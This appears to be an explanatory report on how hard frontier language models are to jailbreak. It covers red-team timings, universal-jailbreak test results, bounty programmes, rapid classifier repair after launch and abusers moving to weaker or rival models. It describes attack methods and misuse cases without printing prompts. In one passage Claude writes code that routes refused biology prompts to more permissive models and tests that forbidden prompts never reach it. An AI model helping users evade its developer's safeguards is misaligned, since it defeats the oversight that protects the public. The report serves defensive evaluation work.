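The AI Security Institute has published the most useful record of how much effort jailbreaking takes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. The UK government describes this as roughly a 40-fold improvement in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

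The improvement is real, but the two times are not directly comparable. The team broke the first model in ten minutes using a public jailbreak it already knew, whereas the seven hours include finding a new one. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric".

He also found large differences within a single model. Getting it to answer biological requests that the developer had tried hard to block took about five hours, while other harmful requests took about ten minutes. A provider that reports only its best-protected subject therefore makes its protections in other subjects look much stronger than they are. Among the latest models of different companies, the time needed ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

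In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate work on safeguards, so a company can't count on its next model being safer just because it is more capable. Despite that progress, his team had broken every model it had tried.

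That remained true of GPT-5.5 in 2026. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The testers were specialists with years of practice, and a novice would probably need much longer.

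FAR.AI ran cheaper, larger tests in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject, such as chemistry or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
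|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 per subject |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 per subject |

More than three quarters of the attacks the expert chose for Grok 4.5 worked as universal jailbreaks, but random attacks produced none for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can evidently protect one subject well while leaving the others open to attack.

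The dollar figures include only what the attacker pays to use the model, not wages, lost accounts or the work of building FAR.AI's tools. The $58 figure is therefore a good basis for comparing models but a poor estimate of what a beginner would spend. The $14,200 figure also depends on how far Timm and colleagues searched. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would. That result is little evidence about other kinds of attack. The $14,200 is also less than half the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice.

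FAR.AI's tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can make a large difference to the results. None of its 1,500 attacks was universal against GPT-5.5 in any subject, including hacking, yet the AI Security Institute had needed only six hours to find one that was. OpenAI had updated the safeguards after the institute's test, which may explain part of the difference. But a skilled tester can also build on an attempt that almost worked, which isn't possible with a fixed list of attacks.

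Testers may find more when the developer cooperates. Burges Salmon reports that the AI Security Institute had deep, non-public access when it tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including versions of the models trained to help with everything. In its review of the year, the institute says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Ordinary attackers don't get that access, but a developer that wants to fix weaknesses before criminals find them has good reason to give it to testers.

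### Signs of a poor test

Anyone who reads that a service "withstood extensive red-teaming" should look for these problems:

| Sign | How it distorts the result | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' accounts are exempt from bans, with no time penalty | The effort looks too low, and nobody learns whether the bans work | How many accounts would each tester have lost? |
| Testers use a fixed list of prompts | The safeguards look stronger than they are against someone who adapts | Could testers change their approach after each failure? |
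| Testers have no budget | The effort looks too high, because real attackers buy accounts and jailbreaks | How much could each tester spend, and on what? |
| Nobody repeats the test after repairs | The result describes safeguards that no longer exist | Who tested the version now in use? |

Testing with exempt accounts can lead a provider to spend money on the wrong defence. In such a test, the automated attack that the AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 would look like a failure of the classifier, and the provider might spend months retraining it. If the provider counted the accounts an attacker would lose because of the attack's many flags, it might find that stricter sign-up checks would be cheaper.

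Red-teaming reports also warrant doubt when they describe a large effort but not its outcome. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6* system card that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is a serious effort, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing what the search found, how long each success took and how many of those attacks still work. OpenAI does say that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes the weakness and tests again.

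Repairs need outside testing as much as the original safeguards do. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Blocking the exact attack that testers reported is fairly easy. The same testers need a few more hours with the new version to find out whether the repair also stops close variations, and ideally someone who hasn't seen the first attack should try too.

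## Responding to new attacks after launch

A red-team result starts to go out of date as soon as the service opens. If ten million people use the service and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour a week trying to break it, they spend 1,000 hours a week in total. In less than two weeks, that exceeds the 1,736 hours that paid red-teamers spent on Constitutional Classifiers++. Most of these users are less skilled than the red-teamers, but their ideas vary more, and only one of them has to succeed. If that person posts the jailbreak on a forum, others can copy it without the effort that the red team measured.

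Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as the service runs. Their testers may spend months looking for weaknesses and can search the internet and buy jailbreaks as an attacker would. The provider also needs a routine for handling whatever the testers or anyone else finds.

### From discovery to repair

A provider can learn of an attack from its own flagged traffic, a bounty programme, public forums or another company. Flagged traffic reveals attackers who fail many times before they succeed. A jailbreak that never triggers the classifier leaves no flags, so the provider may learn of it only when someone reports or discusses it.

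Staff then have to try to reproduce the attack, because some claims are wrong. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic disputes that the published examples show a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

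Reproducing an attack also helps the provider decide how urgent it is. A universal jailbreak needs fixing before the next update, while a trick that unlocks one mildly harmful answer can wait. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Quartz (2026), the draft scores how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily they can turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak.

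Providers usually respond to a new attack by retraining the classifier on examples of it. They should then test the new version on ordinary traffic, because it may also block many legitimate requests that resemble the attack.

A provider should also search its logs for earlier uses of the attack, which can take a lot of reading. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) looked for hidden jailbreaks in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers had a model answer each request, used OpenAI's moderation filter to pick out toxic answers, and read the 1,200 requests behind those answers. They found 54 jailbreaks, or one for every 22 requests they read. At a minute per request, the reading would take 20 hours. A provider can search only the conversations it has kept, so it may miss the weeks when only the first attacker was using the attack.

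Not everyone who turns up in such a search deserves a ban. Many people try a public jailbreak once to see if it works. Their requests are better evidence of their aims than their use of the jailbreak. Someone who used it to ask 30 questions about one weapon needs urgent attention.

Finally, testers attack the repaired version, including with variations on the original attack. If they still get through, the provider has to restrict access. It could switch off one feature, send risky questions to a weaker model, limit the model to verified customers or withdraw it.

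### Repairing a classifier from one example

In 2024, researchers often broke new defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Rapid Response* that providers put less effort into building a perfect defence and more into repairing an imperfect one quickly. They tested this on six known jailbreak strategies, starting with a single successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 variations on each example, and the best of their five methods retrained the input classifier on these variations and harmless requests.

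After the repair, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using altered versions of those strategies succeeded 93.6% less often. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the repair used only the original examples and about 1.3% when it also used the variations. The repaired classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests.

A much simpler method, in which a model wrote text patterns to filter out the attack, also worked well against the original strategies, but its effectiveness dropped more against the altered ones. A provider that retested only with the attack it had received might not notice the difference.

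The tests were still easier than real use. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to break the repaired classifier. They also assumed the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the answer. They warned that rapid repair may not be enough where a single answer can cause substantial harm, and that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks to evade it.

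Later work supports regular retraining. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective, but that jailbreaks change fairly slowly, so a provider that keeps updating its classifier has a reasonable chance of keeping up. The paper also proposed catching radically new attacks by looking for inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules, since all jailbreaks do this.

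### How much time the provider has

Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that retrains its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks it has detected, bought or received through a bounty. If the uplift model predicts that risk will rise above the limit, the developer has one month to correct this by improving its safeguards or restricting access.

To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. Novices in the simulation start their projects at different times and take a long time to finish them, so the risk rises gradually. It crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer who acted within a month would have time to spare.

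None of these times should be copied into a real plan, because Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and the three months come from example numbers. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems unlikely if it is widely shared online. The three months run from the day the jailbreak appears, so a provider that notices it after ten weeks has less than a month left.

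A month is much too long to leave a jailbreak unfixed if it lets someone do serious damage within days, and for some harms even 24 hours is too long. If a provider can't fix a weakness before someone could use it to cause a disaster, it is safer to give the capability only to vetted users from the start.

Daily retraining also protects less against people who work quickly. During red-teaming, the imaginary developer updates its safeguards after every three successful answers or every 24 hours. This assumes that a novice can use at most three answers a day, so he would face an update at least once every three answers. Someone who can use ten a day gets more out of each weakness than the test suggests.

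Retraining is often a small part of the delay. Suppose a provider takes nine days to notice an attack, one to reproduce it, two to retrain the classifier and one to test the repair. Attackers then have 13 days to use the attack. Near-instant retraining would shorten that by about two days, while noticing the attack in three days instead of nine would shorten it by six.

### The suspension of Fable 5

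In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 only days after its public release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, effective immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

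Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

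The repair was quick, but the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, repairs worked less well against altered attacks, and the same may be true of this filter.

The suspension also shows how much a provider harms its customers when it can restrict access only by shutting everyone out. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers hold drills before launch. In a drill, staff could try to switch off one capability, or limit a model to customers whose identity they have already checked, and find out which of these they can't do.

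### What the bounties pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI both run ongoing bounty programmes for jailbreaks in biology, the subject where they are most worried about a universal jailbreak. Applicants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Top reward for a universal jailbreak | $35,000 | $50,000, raised from $25,000 in July 2026 |
| Target | Constitutional Classifiers on its most advanced model | GPT-5.6, and later leading models |
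| Smaller rewards | Sliding scale for detail and accuracy | Possible for partial success |
| Published results of the current programme | None | None |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants free access to a copy of the model with the live classifiers. Participants may use it only for authorised testing, which should make their traffic easier to distinguish from real attacks. The company has since opened a separate programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5.

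OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) grew out of a bounty for GPT-5.5. To win the full $25,000 in that earlier contest, a participant had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). This standard is demanding because someone who gets all five answers but triggers moderation misses the main prize, even though that result would satisfy an attacker with spare accounts.

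Both top rewards are above the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues' novice could spend, so reporting a jailbreak pays better than selling it to one such novice. It may not pay better than selling to many, since a hundred buyers at $1,000 each would bring in $100,000. A provider can also buy jailbreaks itself, as the imaginary developer does whenever the black-market price falls to what a novice might pay.

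The best public results are from a week-long challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025 with HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the event. Four teams shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two combined several separate jailbreaks.

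Outsiders can't tell how many people, if any, have won in the current programmes. Participants in Anthropic's programme need permission to discuss jailbreaks, even repaired ones. Secrecy makes sense before a repair, and perhaps for some time afterwards if the same jailbreak works on other companies' models. But each company could publish, without helping attackers, how many successful jailbreaks people reported, how many hours each took and how long the repairs took.

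### Where blocked users go

Abusers may go elsewhere even when a safeguard works. The researcher who planned the bird flu experiments kept using Anthropic's models and exchanged thousands of messages with the weakest ones.

The developer of the platform for life scientists built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic's first round of bans, he changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models and added an automated test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

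Anthropic accused Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, and other companies of illicit distillation. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They mostly used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers.

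Anthropic sees the bird flu case as a success because the researcher got much less help than a stronger model could have given him. That is convincing for the help he got from Claude, but Anthropic can't see whether he took his harder questions to another company. In the other two cases, the people clearly had alternatives, so the safeguards probably moved much of the work elsewhere instead of stopping it. Nobody has published how useful the competitors' answers were.

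An invented example shows how far off a provider's own figures can be. Suppose it blocks 100 requests that would each have given an abuser one unit of help. He drops 40 of them, tries 40 on the provider's older model, which gives 0.2 units each, and tries 20 on a rival's model, which gives 0.9 each. The provider sees only the 8 units from its older model and concludes that it has prevented 92% of the help. The abuser has received 26 units in total, so the true reduction is 74%, which is still large.

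The three cases may make displacement look more common than it is. People who gave up after a refusal leave little evidence, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report.

When abuse moves to a provider's own older models, the provider can extend the new classifier to them or retire them. Lighter safeguards on a weak model are reasonable if it can't do the dangerous part of the work. But Zhipu needed Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader, and an older model may be good enough for that. A provider should therefore consider what an older model could contribute to a larger project, as well as what it could do alone.

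Providers cannot stop abuse that moves to an attacker's own computers. A China-based researcher who used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare also connected that software to a model running on an internal network. Bans can also come too late. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

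### Sharing findings between companies

When abuse moves to a competitor's service, only the competitor can block it there. Anthropic told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had learned about the platform for life scientists. In the dating-app case, it gave details to the companies whose models produced images and suggested replies, and told Apple and Google how the apps got past their app reviews. It also published some of the studio's web domains and a network address so anyone could look for them.

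Such details, called indicators, can save another company weeks of work. That company can search its own records for the same domain, payment card or reused prompt, and may find the operator before they do much damage. Jailbreaks are also worth sharing, since one may work on several companies' models. But the more people receive a jailbreak, the more likely it is to leak before every company has fixed its classifier.

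Indicators can also go out of date quickly. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rewrite and rebuild it until they no longer did. A fingerprint of an earlier version is of little use for finding the rebuilt one. An operator's habits, such as how they organise a project or word their instructions, are harder to change, but they are also harder for another company to search for automatically.

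When companies share information about abusers, they also share their mistakes. Suppose five companies share their lists of banned users, and 3% of one company's 10,000 bans are wrong. If the other four copy its list automatically, 300 innocent people lose access to five services instead of one, and each has to win five appeals. Even a correct investigation can turn up accounts with little sign of abuse. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

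A company that receives an indicator should treat it as a reason to look at an account, and ban the user only for what it finds there. It also needs to know how the sender obtained the indicator, how confident the sender is and when the information expires. If the sender later reverses a ban, it should tell everyone who received the details.

Privacy rules may prevent a company from passing on what a customer wrote, and if the customer has zero data retention, the company may have nothing to pass on. Competition also discourages sharing, because telling a rival about its weak safeguards helps it improve its product, while publicizing them makes the company's own product look better. Anthropic's report leaves out which companies' models accepted the blocked requests and whether those companies fixed the weakness, so outsiders can't judge how well the sharing worked.

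### What to measure each week

A provider can follow most of this with four numbers, if it counts them carefully:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first use in the logs to the day staff notice the attack | It leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed |
| Time to repair | From detection to a version that passes a new test | It looks short if the clock stops when the new version goes live |
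| Time to return | From a ban to the same person's next account | It leaves out people the provider fails to recognise |
| Successful appeals | As a share of the bans made in the same week | Appeals may take weeks, so recent figures look too good |

The weekly report should separately list the attacks that took longest to notice, because these matter most and averages hide them. If a provider notices 20 attacks within a day and one after six months, the median detection time is a day or less, but the six-month attack probably did most of the harm.

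The provider can estimate what its monitoring misses by having testers run attacks without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff find six of ten planted attacks within a week, they are probably missing many real ones too. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring as one of the aims of its bounty programme.

The average time banned users take to return may rise, and so appear to improve, because the provider has become worse at recognising them. Suppose 100 banned users come back, 50 after a day and 50 after a month. If the provider stops recognising those who return after a day, its average rises from about 15 days to 30, although nobody is taking longer to return. The provider should therefore report how many returning users it recognised as well as how long they took to return.

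Appeals come too late to warn staff that a new classifier is flagging honest users. If a classifier released on Monday flags honest programmers, the first mistaken bans may follow on Wednesday and the first successful appeals a few weeks later. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic will usually change within hours. A sudden rise is a good reason to return to the old version while staff find the cause, unless the old version has a weakness that attackers are already exploiting.
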